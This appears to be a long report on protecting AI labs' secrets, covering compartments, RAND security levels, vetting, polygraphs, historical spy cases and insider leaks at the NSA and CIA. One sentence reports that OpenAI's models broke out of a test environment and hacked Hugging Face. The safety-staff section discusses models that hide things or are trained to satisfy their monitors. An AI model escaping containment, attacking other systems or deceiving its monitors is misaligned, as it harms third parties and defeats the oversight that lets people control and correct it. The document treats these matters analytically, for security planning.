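| 2 | Managers share sensitive work only with teams that need it | A summary from the other team's leader | She has no access to the other team's files |
| 3 | Named compartments with access lists | A summary sent through a logged channel | Software enforces the lists and flags unusual requests |
| 4 | Separate encryption keys, and two people to approve access | A summary with a hidden mark that identifies her copy | Control of her team's servers does not unlock the other team's data |
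| 5 | Separate buildings, staff and suppliers | A summary carried over by hand | No network connects the two teams |

Dr Chen gets much the same summary at every level from 2 upwards. The higher levels mainly make it harder for a thief to get from her files to the recipe. Moving from level 1 to level 2 is therefore well worth doing, because it keeps the full recipe out of her account and requires only a conversation between two managers.

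The higher levels increasingly restrict people. At level 3, staff sign a separate non-disclosure agreement for each compartment, refer to it by a codeword and cannot use their own devices for research. RAND's researchers think defence contractors already manage restrictions like these. At level 4, the lab searches people as they leave secure areas, approves their foreign travel and requires them to report relationships that could expose them to pressure. Its operating systems also track copies of sensitive files and block unauthorised transfers.

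Level 5 bans remote work on the protected insights, and staff may have to live on site or next door. Only people with a clearance from one national government, or an equivalent check, may see the most sensitive work. Nobody may belong to two of the top compartments at once. RAND's researchers admit that this rule is especially hard on AI research, which often requires combining ideas from several areas. Even with these measures, they say only that such a system "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority state operations.

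The experts broadly agreed on levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about expensive physical measures such as shielded rooms. Computers and screens give off faint radio signals that a nearby receiver can pick up, and shielding blocks them. Most of the experts with an intelligence background thought shielded rooms were essential against a hostile state. Some experts from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that the rooms were necessary or worth the cost.

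Past cases give the intelligence experts some support. In 1945 the Soviet Union gave the American embassy in Moscow a carved wooden seal with a listening device inside, which the Americans did not find until 1952. In 2014 researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recovered intelligible speech from a silent video of a crisp packet, which vibrated slightly as someone talked nearby.

These examples show what is possible, but a spy will normally choose an easier method. The leading labs reportedly protect their weights at around level 3, and a state can probably still get in through a careless employee or a badly configured server. For now, the sceptics seem right about what a lab should buy first. The intelligence experts are right that a lab aiming for level 5 would eventually need the rooms. Building and accrediting them can take years, so the lab would have to start planning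 well before it needs them.

### One recipe, three teams

Suppose a lab divides a training method among three teams, each of which can read only its own files. The data team chooses and cleans the text the model learns from. The architecture team designs the network and chooses its training settings. The reinforcement-learning team then trains the model further by setting it tasks and rewarding good answers.

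A spy in one team gets only part of the method, but somebody has to put the parts together. The engineers who launch the training run need to know which data, network and settings to use. The research director who allocates computing power needs to know what each team is trying, and the administrators of the computing cluster can probably read whatever runs on it. RAND's researchers suggest that software should assemble the sensitive parts only when a job needs them and remove the assembled version afterwards. This leaves fewer complete copies to steal, but it wouldn't stop one of the few people who understand how the parts fit together from passing on what they know, as Klaus Fuchs did when he gave the Soviet Union atomic bomb secrets from Los Alamos.

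Dividing knowledge also stops teams from tracing faults that start in another team's work. If the model's error rate suddenly jumps halfway through training, the cause might be a batch of garbled text or a setting that makes the network unstable. The architecture team can check the settings but can't open the batch, and even if the data team finds garbled text there, it can't tell whether the settings would have caused the jump anyway.

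The reinforcement-learning team has a similar problem if the finished model does surprisingly well on a mathematics test. The team's rewards may have worked, or the test answers may have been in the original training text, which only the data team can search. If the model does badly, the rewards may be at fault, or the network may have learned too little mathematics beforehand for the rewards to work.

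A troubleshooter with access to all three compartments might settle such questions in an afternoon, but would then be one more person who knows the whole recipe. Written summaries like Dr Chen's avoid this, but their writers have to guess what the reader needs to know, and the Army guessed wrong at Oak Ridge.

The value of compartments depends partly on how much they slow research. A lab that is a year ahead of its nearest rival would lose six months of that lead if compartments slowed its research by a quarter for two years. It would lose the whole year if the rival stole everything. So even if compartments prevented all theft, they would give this lab a longer expected lead only if the chance of theft without them was more than one in two. If they slowed research by only a tenth, that threshold would fall to one in five.

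These slowdowns are invented, and the sum leaves out the harm that a dangerous method could do in the wrong hands. But the lost time matters. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a language model to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab that falls six months behind needs about 1.7 times as much computing power to get the same result.

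### How a lab differs from a weapons project

An AI researcher who leaves a company can take its methods to a competitor, and may not even realise that some of what they remember is a trade secret. No rival American firm was building an atomic bomb in 1944, so a physicist who left Los Alamos had no competitor to take its methods to. Information about AI companies also spreads through gossip. *How useful is the information you get*, from the AI safety group Redwood Research, says its author often hears about one AI company from friends at another.

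Some of the most valuable ideas in AI are short enough to pass on in conversation. RAND's experts thought that the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design behind modern language models, could have leaked through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. A thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to use such an idea, much as the Soviet Union still had to build reactors. But an AI lab's main rivals already have all three, whereas only the United States had a large uranium plant in 1945.

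Many AI secrets, however, don't need to be kept for long. Some give a lab an advantage for only a few weeks before someone else finds the same idea or a better one replaces it. Setting up a compartment for such an idea could take longer than the idea stays valuable. A lab would do better to reserve strict protection for the few methods that rivals are unlikely to find soon and could use in many models.

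Publication is another difficulty. AI researchers are used to discussing their work at conferences, and they may not know which details their employer considers secret. RAND recommends that a lab at level 4 review papers, blog posts and social media profiles that might touch on sensitive insights. Such reviews could put off researchers who want public credit for their work, and they can easily find another employer.

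Finally, a lab sells its product to the public, and customers can learn something about a model's architecture by studying its answers and timing its responses. RAND's researchers cite reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, as an example of an idea that outsiders can easily notice and reproduce. Compartments can protect such an idea until the product goes on sale, but not for long afterwards.

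That may be less true of the strongest models in future. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that staff at both companies were worried about releasing their most powerful systems. If a lab keeps a model for its own use, customers cannot study it for clues to the lab's methods, so compartments would protect those methods for longer. But fewer outsiders could check the model for dangers.

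### What the labs have done

OpenAI is the best-known example of a lab using compartments. OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats* reports that the company began tightening its security in 2024 and sped up after DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released a rival model in January 2025. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (2025), which summarises a *Financial Times* report, OpenAI adopted a system called "tenting", in which only people admitted to a project could see its code and data or discuss it. TechRadar's *OpenAI is reportedly upping security following rumored foreign threats* adds that only pre-approved staff could discuss one such project, the reasoning model o1, in shared parts of the office.

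Tenting reportedly made it harder for teams to work together and slowed development. "You either had everything or nothing," one person told the *Financial Times*. Under the Manhattan Project's need-to-know rules, all-or-nothing access would have been a security failure as well as a nuisance. The same person said OpenAI later gave more people access to the particular projects they needed, without opening others to them. The sources are anonymous, but the complaint is believable because a new system of compartments is likely to start out too crude, and a lab can refine it only after seeing whose work it has blocked.

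In RAND's terms, tenting resembles part of level 3. It is less clear how well dividing knowledge this way works. Redwood Research estimates that a technical employee at an AI company probably closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-informed outside researcher and the chief executive. This is one outsider's guess, but if it is roughly right, a foreign intelligence service would still learn a great deal by recruiting a single engineer.

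Compartments also do little to prevent accidental publication. *What You Can Learn From Anthropic's No Good, Very Bad Week* (Shazhaev, 2026) describes two leaks at Anthropic in March 2026. A badly configured system left nearly 3,000 internal files open to the public, and five days later a routine update accidentally included source code for Claude Code, the company's programming tool. Bad configuration is one of the weaknesses that RAND's experts thought even an amateur could exploit.

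AI tools can also leak secrets between compartments. A coding assistant that can read a lab's entire codebase may suggest one team's secret method to a programmer on another team, without anyone intending it. At level 4, RAND's researchers would ban assistants that send data to an outside company. A frontier lab could run its own model instead, but to keep its compartments separate, it would have to limit each copy to one compartment's files and keep secret methods out of the assistant's training data.

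Labs now have to tighten security because of how their own models behave. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI announced new security protocols in August 2026, after its models broke out of a test environment in July and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face.

### Letting safety staff see across the walls

Safety staff need to see more of a lab's work than most researchers do. To judge whether a model is hiding something, they may need to know which behaviour the reinforcement-learning team rewarded, whether the training text described the safety tests, and whether anyone trained the model to satisfy the system that monitors it. In a strictly divided lab, different teams would hold these facts, and perhaps no team would see a problem. RAND's level 2 includes protection for whistleblowers, but this helps only if an employee knows enough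 to realise that something is wrong.

Secrecy between companies has drawbacks too. *On closed-door AI safety research* argues that when labs keep safety research to themselves, others probably repeat the work, and rival labs may build more capable models without the best safety techniques. A lab could share its safety methods and divide up only the rest of its knowledge, but some methods belong to both groups. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, makes models both better behaved and more useful. RAND's researchers cite it as an insight that would have been very valuable to a thief before its inventors published it.

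The usual reply is that a lab can clear safety staff for several compartments, which levels 2 to 4 allow. At level 5, this conflicts with the ban on belonging to two top compartments, which lets a person hold only a "tightly related set". A lab could interpret that phrase broadly enough to cover a safety reviewer, but doing so often would make the ban largely ineffective.

Anyone with such wide access would also be an obvious target for a foreign intelligence service. But the lab already has to trust some people with the whole training recipe. If there are 20 of them, clearing five safety reviewers raises the number by a quarter. That adds risk, but the risk is probably greater if nobody responsible for safety can see the whole training process.

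METR, an outside evaluator that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, protects the secrets of several companies by dividing its own staff by project. According to METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers evaluating an unreleased model can see its answers. They refer to the model by an animal codename such as "playful-panda", and to its developer as the "playful-panda lab". New staff practise answering awkward questions, and the organisation keeps a log of slips and near misses. METR also warns that staff can give something away even by denying that they have access to one model, because people may draw conclusions when they refuse to deny having access to another.

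This is METR's own description of how evaluators protect what a lab gives them, and the lab still decides how much to give. In RAND's level 3 example, the owner of the compartment authorises the summary that Dr Chen receives. That may be reasonable for a colleague with a technical question, but it is a poor way to run a safety review, because the team under review could decide what its reviewers see. Somebody outside that team needs the power to grant the reviewers access.

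## Vetting people and finding spies

However a lab divides its knowledge, it has to decide whom to let into each compartment. Governments make these decisions through security clearances, and they keep checking cleared people for as long as they stay in sensitive jobs. The American system covers millions of people, and several of the most damaging spies in the country's history passed its vetting. Agencies usually caught those spies by means other than vetting, some of which no company could use.

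### How a clearance works

According to RAND, people can get a security clearance only if a government agency sponsors them and their official duties require classified information. Most employees of AI labs could not get one, because their employer's secrets are not classified. The government's *PV Basics Fact Sheet* explains that agencies base the depth of an investigation on how much damage someone in the job could do.

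The applicant fills in a questionnaire, Standard Form 86, about past homes and jobs, relatives, foreign contacts, debts, drug use and criminal record. Investigators check the answers against police, credit and other records. For a top secret clearance, they also interview the applicant and people who know them. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) carries out about 95% of investigations, according to GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* (2025), an audit for Congress. The CIA, FBI and NSA can run their own. The CIA and NSA also give applicants a polygraph, or lie-detector test.

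An adjudicator then weighs the findings against 13 published guidelines, on matters such as foreign influence, debt and personal conduct, and decides whether to grant the clearance. A single fact rarely settles a case. For example, an applicant with relatives abroad may still get a clearance if the adjudicator thinks a foreign government could not use them to pressure the applicant.

People with security clearances used to face a new investigation every few years. DCSA stopped offering almost all of these investigations at the end of June 2026, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026). It now enrols people in continuous vetting, in which software repeatedly checks their names against government and public records. An official looks into anything the software finds, such as an arrest.

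Vetting still depends heavily on what people admit. Benjamin Bishop, a defence contractor with a top secret clearance, met a Chinese graduate student at a conference in 2011, began an affair with her and gave her classified information. The rules required him to declare his foreign contacts, but he changed her name on the forms to a masculine version (Herbig, 2017, *The Expanding Spectrum of Espionage by Americans, 1947–2015*).

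### How many people, and how long they wait

About 5.4 million people were eligible for classified information or a sensitive job on 1 October 2022, according to GAO. Many of them never see classified information. The Federation of American Scientists' *Security-Cleared Population Continues to Shrink* put the number of people with top secret clearances at 1.36 million in late 2015. DCSA continuously vetted about 4.18 million people in fiscal year 2025, according to its *Personnel Vetting* (2025).

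The Performance Accountability Council publishes waiting times for the fastest 90% of cases across the government. Its figures for April to June 2026 are projections and include some sensitive jobs that don't need a clearance. ClearanceJobs, a trade website, reported DCSA's averages for contractors, which include the slowest cases.

| | Secret | Top secret |
|---|---|---|
| Whole government, fastest 90% | 82 days | 146 days |
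| Official target | 40 days | 75 days |
| Contractors, all cases | 197 days | 243 days |

An AI lab should probably plan on the contractors' figures, since its staff would enter the clearance system the same way. A contractor's top secret clearance takes 243 days, including 97 for the investigation and 126 for the adjudication.

Official waiting times may be unreliable. GAO found errors in 36 of the 42 it checked for spring 2024, mainly because DCSA had left out too many slow cases. DCSA has since corrected its method. The wait for top secret clearances seems to have shortened recently, and was 220 days in the summer of 2025 according to the council's figures.

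About 80% of workers going through federal vetting can start work after a quick preliminary check, according to the Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report Supplemental Metrics* (2026). The same document shows that continuous vetting has created a growing backlog, with alerts awaiting a full investigation rising from 9,000 to 27,000 between April and June 2026.

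### The arithmetic of rare spies

A polygraph records heart rate and other bodily signs while an examiner asks questions. The National Research Council's *The Polygraph and Lie Detection* (2003), the standard scientific review, found that fear of the test can produce the same signs as lying. It drew on 57 studies of specific incidents, mostly mock crimes, and found that the polygraph did much better than chance in such cases. But screening questions are vaguer, such as whether someone has ever revealed classified information, and the review's committee thought the polygraph was almost certainly less accurate for screening.

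The committee then generously assumed that the polygraph had an accuracy of 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and imagined testing 10,000 employees, 10 of whom were spies. Examiners can choose how suspicious a result must be to count as a fail.

| Setting | Spies who fail | Loyal staff who fail | Spies who pass | Chance that a person who fails is a spy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
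| Sensitive | 8 | 1,598 | 2 | About 1 in 200 |
| Strict | 2 | 39 | 8 | About 1 in 20 |

The last column follows from Bayes' rule. Let p be the share of employees who are spies, s the share of spies who fail and f the share of loyal staff who fail. The chance that a person who fails is a spy is

sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

At the sensitive setting, s is 0.8, f is 0.16 and p is 0.001, so the chance that someone who fails is a spy is about 0.005. Loyal staff outnumber spies by 999 to 1, so even a modest error rate among them produces far more false fails than correct ones. The test would have to fail fewer than one loyal employee in a thousand, about 1/200 of the rate here, for a fail to have an even chance of indicating a spy.

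Requiring stronger evidence to fail someone on a polygraph protects loyal staff but lets most spies pass, and they can then cite the result as evidence of their loyalty. The National Research Council warned that agencies which trust the polygraph too much may relax their other defences. It advised that, if agencies use the test at all, they should treat a fail only as a reason to investigate further. The Council accepted that polygraphs probably deter some spies and prompt some confessions, but this happens because people believe in the test, whether or not it is accurate.

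In 2006 the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, stopped screening people with polygraphs unless it had a specific cause, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Polygraph Use by the Department of Energy*.

The same test is more useful once a secret has gone missing and investigators have a short list. If one of ten suspects is guilty, failing the test at the sensitive setting raises a suspect's chance of being guilty from 10% to about 36%. That isn't enough to fire anyone, but it helps investigators decide where to look next. Similarly, the US Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 bars most private companies from screening staff with polygraphs but lets them test suspects in some theft investigations.

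Automated monitoring has the same problem. Suppose a lab's software scores 5,000 people's computer use every working day and wrongly flags each person on one day in a thousand, on average. Over 250 working days, this produces about 1,250 false alarms. A thief who copies files on ten days, with an 80% chance of detection each time, adds about eight true ones. The security team will almost certainly receive at least one true alarm, but it has to recognise it among more than a thousand false ones.

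The lab can improve these odds by watching for acts that honest staff almost never commit, such as reading raw weight files, or by requiring two unrelated signs before anyone investigates. Repeating the same test helps much less, because an employee who was nervous the first time will probably be nervous again.

### Ames, Hanssen and Montes

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who worked against the Soviet Union, began selling secrets to Moscow in April 1985. He passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 before the FBI arrested him in February 1994. The Soviet Union executed about ten of the agents he betrayed, some of whom another American spying for Moscow had also named.

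The Senate Intelligence Committee's 1994 inquiry found that the CIA had overlooked many warning signs about Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer who spied for Moscow, including heavy drinking and poor work. In 1989 Ames paid $540,000 in cash for a house on a salary of less than $70,000. A colleague reported his spending that year, but the CIA's check of his finances took years. Ames said the money came from his Colombian wife's family, and the agency was slow to verify this.

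That other spy was Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who worked in counterintelligence. He spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 until his arrest in 2001. The Justice Department's inspector general reviewed the case in 2003 and blamed long-standing weaknesses in the FBI's internal security more than any great skill of Hanssen's. The bureau never gave him a polygraph and failed to follow up a 1990 warning from his brother-in-law, another FBI agent. When investigators became sure that Moscow had another source, they spent years pursuing an innocent CIA officer.

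Ana Montes was the senior Cuba analyst at the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). Marta Velazquez, a fellow student who was already a Cuban agent, recruited her in 1984, before she began working in intelligence. According to Herbig, the two women travelled to Cuba on false passports in 1985 for training that included practice polygraphs. Montes passed a DIA polygraph in 1994. In 1996 a colleague voiced suspicions, and a security officer interviewed her but found too little evidence to pursue the matter. She memorised much of what she read at work and typed it up at home, so a search of her bag would have found nothing.

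Vetting failed differently in each case. The CIA had evidence against Ames and didn't act on it, while the FBI hardly checked Hanssen. Montes had prepared for the checks, and she had no unexplained wealth because she spied out of conviction rather than for money. A better polygraph might have caught Ames, but his bank records would have been more reliable evidence.

### When people start to spy

Herbig's study for the Defense Department covers 209 Americans who began spying or committing related crimes between 1947 and 2015. When they began, 138 held a security clearance, 62 did not, and the status of the other nine is unknown. So about two-thirds had already passed the government's vetting.

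Most of the 138 probably began spying after they were hired, but the fact that they were cleared at the start doesn't prove it. Cuba recruited Montes before she joined the DIA. It also told Kendall Myers, another recruit, to find a job with access to secrets, and he spent years at the State Department. An entry check had at least some chance of stopping recruits like these, but it couldn't stop an honest employee from becoming a spy after running into debt or growing bitter ten years later.

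Among the 67 spies who began after 1989, half were 40 or older, and 60% volunteered. Their most common first step was to contact a foreign embassy. Money was still the most common motive, but it applied to only 28%, down from 45% of those who began in the 1980s. Divided loyalties came second, at 22%. Because 68% received no payment, checks on bank accounts will miss many modern spies.

Spies without a security clearance are also relevant to AI labs, because nearly everyone at a lab would lack one. Herbig found that about a third of these spies worked through an accomplice who had access, often a spouse or friend. Ten relied on their memory of secrets they had once been allowed to see.

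These figures cover only publicly known cases, so they are a poor guide to the most careful spies, but they suggest that spying is rare. Of the people who began spying after 1989, 37 held a clearance when they began, or about 1.4 a year. If four million people held clearances, the true number of spies was ten times the known number, and each spied for ten years, about one cleared person in 28,000 would be a spy at any given time. At that rate, about 5,600 loyal people would fail the polygraph at its sensitive setting for each spy it caught.

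A leading AI lab might have a far higher share of spies, because its small workforce holds so many valuable secrets. Los Alamos had at least three spies among about 2,000 workers. Even at that rate, the test would have failed more than 130 loyal people for each spy.

### Catching spies from the other side

Agencies have had more success getting information from the service that runs the spy. A foreign service has to communicate with its agents, pay them and keep files on them, and any of these can expose the agents. This approach also avoids the base-rate problem, because investigators begin with evidence that a spy exists.

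Venona, the American codebreaking programme that exposed the atomic spy Klaus Fuchs, is the best-known example. Soviet clerks turned each message into numbers with a codebook, then added random digits from a pad. If nobody ever reuses the digits, a codebreaker cannot recover the message. But in 1942, under pressure of war, Soviet printers produced thousands of duplicate pages. Suppose two coded messages, A and B, went out with the same random digits, K. Subtracting one from the other removes the digits:

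(A + K) − (B + K) = A − B

Codebreakers could then guess common words in one message and see whether they made sense of the other. Army codebreakers began this work, known as Venona, in 1943, and the NSA continued it until 1980. They read all or part of about 3,000 messages, which mostly used cover names. FBI agents had to identify the people behind the names from clues such as travel dates and jobs, and many remain unidentified. A Soviet spy inside the programme, the Army linguist William Weisband, told Moscow about it within a few years of the first successes.

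Defectors can expose spies more quickly. In August 1985 Vitaly Yurchenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, defected to the United States and described two KGB sources whose names he didn't know. They turned out to be Ronald Pelton, formerly of the NSA, and Edward Howard, formerly of the CIA. Herbig lists both among the spies who sold secrets from memory. Ames, who was already spying for the KGB, was one of the CIA officers who questioned Yurchenko.

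Howard's case also shows what can go wrong when screening works. The CIA dismissed him in 1983 after polygraph tests revealed drug use and petty theft. He left angry, with detailed knowledge of the agency's work in Moscow, and later escaped to the Soviet Union.

The FBI identified Hanssen by buying part of his file from a former Russian intelligence officer, reportedly for $7 million. The material included a recording of his voice and a bag with his fingerprints. In Montes's case, clues from Cuban communications reportedly pointed to an unnamed agent, and a DIA investigator matched them to her.

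These methods depend on luck and can take decades. Agencies also tell others as little as possible about them, because a foreign service that learns of a leak will close it. But agencies used them to find Fuchs, Hanssen and Montes, whom years of vetting had missed. Private companies mostly cannot use these methods.

### Vetting at an AI lab

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) contains the fullest plan for vetting AI staff. It is a first draft from the task force that wants labs to be able to reach the top of RAND's security scale. The plan assigns every job one of five sensitivity levels, based on how close the job brings someone to the most important models.

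| Level | Checks | What staff agree to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | A disclosure form modelled on the government's | Confidentiality and monitoring |
| 3 | The same form | Also reporting foreign contacts and limiting outside work |
| 4 | Also interviews with the employee and referees | Also reporting travel and needing a second person's approval for critical actions |
| 5 | The same interviews, with the closest monitoring | Also special rules for handling weights and restrictions after leaving |

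The lab would repeat the checks every 18 months at level 1 and every 13 months at level 5. Only people at level 5 could enter the most secure areas without an escort, and two of them would have to be present at all times. Frequent rechecks make sense because many spies already had a clearance when they began spying. The two-person rule is probably more useful, since it doesn't depend on the lab judging anyone's character correctly.

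Thiergart and colleagues admit that private vetting has limits. A lab can use only records that a private employer may lawfully see, and federal law generally requires the applicant's permission before an outside firm compiles a background report. Their draft leaves open how well the monitoring would comply with privacy laws in Illinois and in California, where several leading labs are based. California also refuses to enforce most agreements not to work for a competitor, which limits the restrictions a lab can place on former staff. A lab can still enforce confidentiality agreements with former employees, but it may struggle to prove a breach.

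Many leading AI researchers were born outside the United States, and the draft does not settle how to screen people who are not US citizens. The government grants security clearances only to citizens, with rare exceptions. Most private employers cannot do the same, because federal law forbids them to discriminate by national origin and, in many cases, by citizenship. There are exceptions for jobs where a law or government contract requires a clearance or citizenship.

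Excluding foreign-born staff would also be a crude defence. An earlier edition of Herbig's study, quoted by Secrecy News, found that 65% of American spies were born in the United States. The foreign-born share is still higher than in the general population, and foreign services put pressure on people through relatives in their home countries. But these studies cover only American citizens, and investigators may look harder at immigrants, as critics said they did with Wen Ho Lee, the Taiwanese-born Los Alamos scientist. Even if foreign-born researchers were several times as likely to spy, nearly all would be loyal, and a lab that excluded them would lose many of its best people to rivals.

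It would be more sensible to ask everyone in a sensitive job about foreign contacts and pressures, and to make it safe to report them. An engineer whose parents receive a visit from a foreign security service needs to know that telling the employer won't end their career.

There is still little public evidence of foreign intelligence services recruiting lab staff. The NSA has said that foreign spies are targeting AI companies' people, but Reuters' report of the statement describes no case. Prosecutors have not publicly tied the engineer accused of planting a recorder at OpenAI to another state. More is publicly known about chip companies. In March 2025, Taiwanese investigators accused SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, of using a company registered in Samoa as cover to recruit engineers illegally in Taiwan. Illegal hiring by a competitor is a different offence from spying, but it also takes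 know-how out of a company.

### What government help could add

Thiergart and colleagues suggest three ways to involve the government: classified contracts, arrangements for sharing information, and new legal powers. A classified contract would let an agency sponsor clearances for some staff. This might suit the few people who guard the weights, but contractors wait eight months for a top secret clearance, which is a long time in AI research. Requiring clearances would also exclude most non-citizens.

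Sharing information looks more promising, because an agency could check the names of both citizens and non-citizens against its files. A warning that a foreign service already has a source inside the lab would be more valuable still, even if it didn't name the source, because the lab could then concentrate on the people who had access to whatever leaked.

Such warnings could also hurt innocent people. A researcher may have met a foreign intelligence officer at a conference without knowing it, or share a name with someone who did. People who are refused a government clearance can usually learn the reasons and appeal, but a researcher whom a lab quietly rejects after a call from an agency might never find out why. The National Research Council's advice on polygraphs applies here too. A warning should start an investigation, and the employee should get to give their side before losing their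 job.

A lab that suspects someone of spying will want to cut off their access at once, whereas counterintelligence officers often prefer to watch a spy for months to collect evidence and identify contacts. The FBI was still watching Montes at the time of the September 11 attacks in 2001. According to Herbig, it then rushed to arrest her for fear that she would tell Cuba about American war plans. An AI lab that calls in the FBI could face the same choice between cutting off a researcher with access to its best model and leaving them in place to be watched. It would do well to decide beforehand how long a suspect may stay at work and which files to quietly put out of their reach.

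## Stopping insiders from copying files

People vetted and let into a compartment can legitimately open its secret files, so other controls have to stop them from leaving with copies. Between 2013 and 2023, the NSA, the CIA and the Air National Guard all lost large amounts of secret material to vetted insiders. Official investigators later worked out how the controls had failed.

### How the controls work

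Every computer network needs administrators, who install software, repair faults and decide who can open which files. An administrator can often read everything on the system, and sometimes erase the record of doing so. Agencies therefore try to have as few administrators as possible and give each one only the powers the job requires. For example, someone who repairs a storage server doesn't need to read the documents on it, and encryption can prevent it.

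A system can require a second person's approval for the most sensitive actions, such as entering a server room or copying a protected file. A thief then needs an accomplice, or a colleague who approves requests without reading them. The rule slows work, so it suits only a few actions.

Logs record who opened, copied or sent which files. They help only if the thief cannot alter them and a person or program checks them soon enough to act.

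Memory sticks and discs are an easy way to get files off a network that has no internet connection. An agency can block them on almost every computer and authorise a few staff, whom the NSA calls data transfer agents, to move files for everyone else. If a network has outside connections, filters can limit where data goes and how much leaves each hour.

People can still photograph a screen or, like the Cuban spy Ana Montes, memorise what they read. The controls work best against someone who copies files in bulk.

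### Snowden and the NSA's repairs

Edward Snowden, a contractor at an NSA site in Hawaii, took about 1.5 million classified and sensitive documents between August 2012 and May 2013, by the Defense Department inspector general's count. He gave some to journalists, whose articles revealed that the NSA was collecting the phone records of most Americans. A federal appeals court later ruled that programme unlawful, and many people regard him as a whistleblower. His motive made little difference to the agency's security staff, because a foreign spy in the same job could have taken the same files.

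That June the NSA began 40 repairs, which it called Secure-the-Net. According to FCW's *Watchdog* (2017), they were meant to tighten data controls and user monitoring. Two years later the agency told Congress it had finished 34 of them.

At Congress's request, the inspector general's auditors visited four sites in 2016 and examined seven of the measures that dealt with privileged users, meaning administrators and others with unusual powers over the network. The audit was secret until The New York Times' *Post-Snowden Efforts to Secure N.S.A. Data Fell Short, Report Says* described a redacted version, which the newspaper had obtained by suing under the Freedom of Information Act. The copy held by the National Security Archive gives these results.

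| Measure | What the auditors found |
|---|---|
| Sort administrators into tiers with different powers | Done |
| Count the administrators | Done |
| Require two people for access to server rooms | Partly done, with server racks unlocked at three of the four sites |
| Require a second proof of identity from administrators | Partly done, leaving out some high-risk users |
| Monitor privileged users with software | Not fully done |
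| Reduce the number of privileged users | Not done, and the number rose |
| Reduce the number of data transfer agents | Not done, and the number rose |

The NSA could not show that it had reduced the number of privileged users or data transfer agents because it had never known how many there were. Officials had kept the list of privileged users by hand in a spreadsheet, which they no longer had. Their list of data transfer agents had become corrupted in the months before Snowden's theft came to light. Motherboard called the lack of reliable lists one of the audit's alarming revelations.

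To count its data transfer agents properly, the agency made everyone who wanted the role apply again in early 2014. Fewer people applied than the agency had guessed were agents before, so officials recorded a reduction and marked the measure complete. The number of agents grew steadily over the next 12 months. The agency did much the same with privileged users.

The auditors blamed the lack of a plan. A senior NSA technology official told them repeatedly that the agency had put taking action ahead of assessing specific risks. The NSA did not assess the risks until April 2016, almost three years after it began work on the security measures. In some cases, staff told others that a measure was complete before they wrote the internal report on it.

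In its reply the NSA called its progress "a good news story" and pointed out that no single measure could remove the danger. The auditors agreed that the agency had reduced some of the risk, and three years is not long to rebuild the controls on a large network. But these repairs had a deadline and the director's attention, and they followed the most embarrassing leak in the agency's history. An AI lab that announces similar measures after a smaller scare may well do worse, and no inspector general would tell outsiders if it did.

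### Martin and the Shadow Brokers

The inspector general's office issued its audit on 29 August 2016. Two days earlier, FBI agents had arrested Harold Martin, another NSA contractor, at his home in Maryland. He had taken secret material home for about twenty years while working for a series of companies that supplied staff to the government. Agents seized roughly 50 terabytes of data, not all of it classified, along with stacks of paper.

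Prosecutors never showed that Martin had given anything to anyone, and his lawyers described him as a hoarder. He pleaded guilty to keeping national defence information and was sentenced to nine years in prison in 2019. The NSA reportedly learned of him from Kaspersky, a Russian security company, after a Twitter account linked to him sent odd messages to the company's researchers.

Two weeks before his arrest, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers had begun publishing the NSA's own hacking tools. Government Executive's *NSA Still Vulnerable to Insider Threats, Watchdog Found* (2017) links the breach to Russian sources, but the public doesn't know for certain who the group was or how it got the tools, which may have come from an insider, a careless employee or a break-in. The case is therefore better evidence of what happens after a theft than of how to prevent one.

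In April 2017 the group published EternalBlue, a tool that exploited a flaw in Microsoft Windows which the NSA had kept secret for its own use. Microsoft had released a fix a month earlier, but many organisations had not installed it. In May, hackers whom the US government later linked to North Korea built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread between computers, locked their files and demanded payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted around a third of hospital trusts, which had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments.

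In June, Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, which used EternalBlue as one of several ways to spread. Its targets were in Ukraine, but it quickly got into the networks of multinational companies. The shipping firm Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 computers. US officials put the worldwide damage at about $10 billion.

Within three months of the release, two hostile states had used an American tool in attacks that hurt American allies and companies, and neither had needed to steal it.

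### Vault 7

On 7 March 2017 WikiLeaks began publishing documents about the CIA's hacking tools under the name Vault 7. The CIA's *WikiLeaks Task Force Final Report* (2017) calls this the largest data loss in the agency's history. An employee had taken the material in the spring of 2016, and the CIA did not notice for a year. The report says "we might still be unaware of the loss" if the employee had given the material to a foreign state instead of a publisher.

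The task force could determine only that the employee had taken between 180 gigabytes and 34 terabytes, because the network where programmers built the tools had no user monitoring.

Users of that network shared administrators' passwords and could access old data indefinitely. The agency had no effective controls on removable media, and most of the sensitive tools were not in compartments. The task force blamed a culture that "too often prioritized creativity and collaboration at the expense of security".

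The network had nevertheless passed its security review and met all the CIA's requirements at the time. The agency monitored its main office network well but largely let the units running "mission systems", the specialised networks for operational work, decide how to protect them. No single officer had the power to make every system secure, so nobody was accountable when a system was insecure.

In a 2020 letter, Senator Ron Wyden argued that it had been a mistake to exempt the intelligence agencies from the basic cybersecurity rules that apply to the rest of the government. Vault 7 strongly supports his argument, since a well-run company would have had several of the missing safeguards.

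In 2022 a jury convicted Joshua Schulte, a former CIA programmer who had fallen out with colleagues and managers, of the theft. In 2024 a judge sentenced him to 40 years in prison for it and for other crimes, including possessing child abuse images.

### Teixeira and his supervisors

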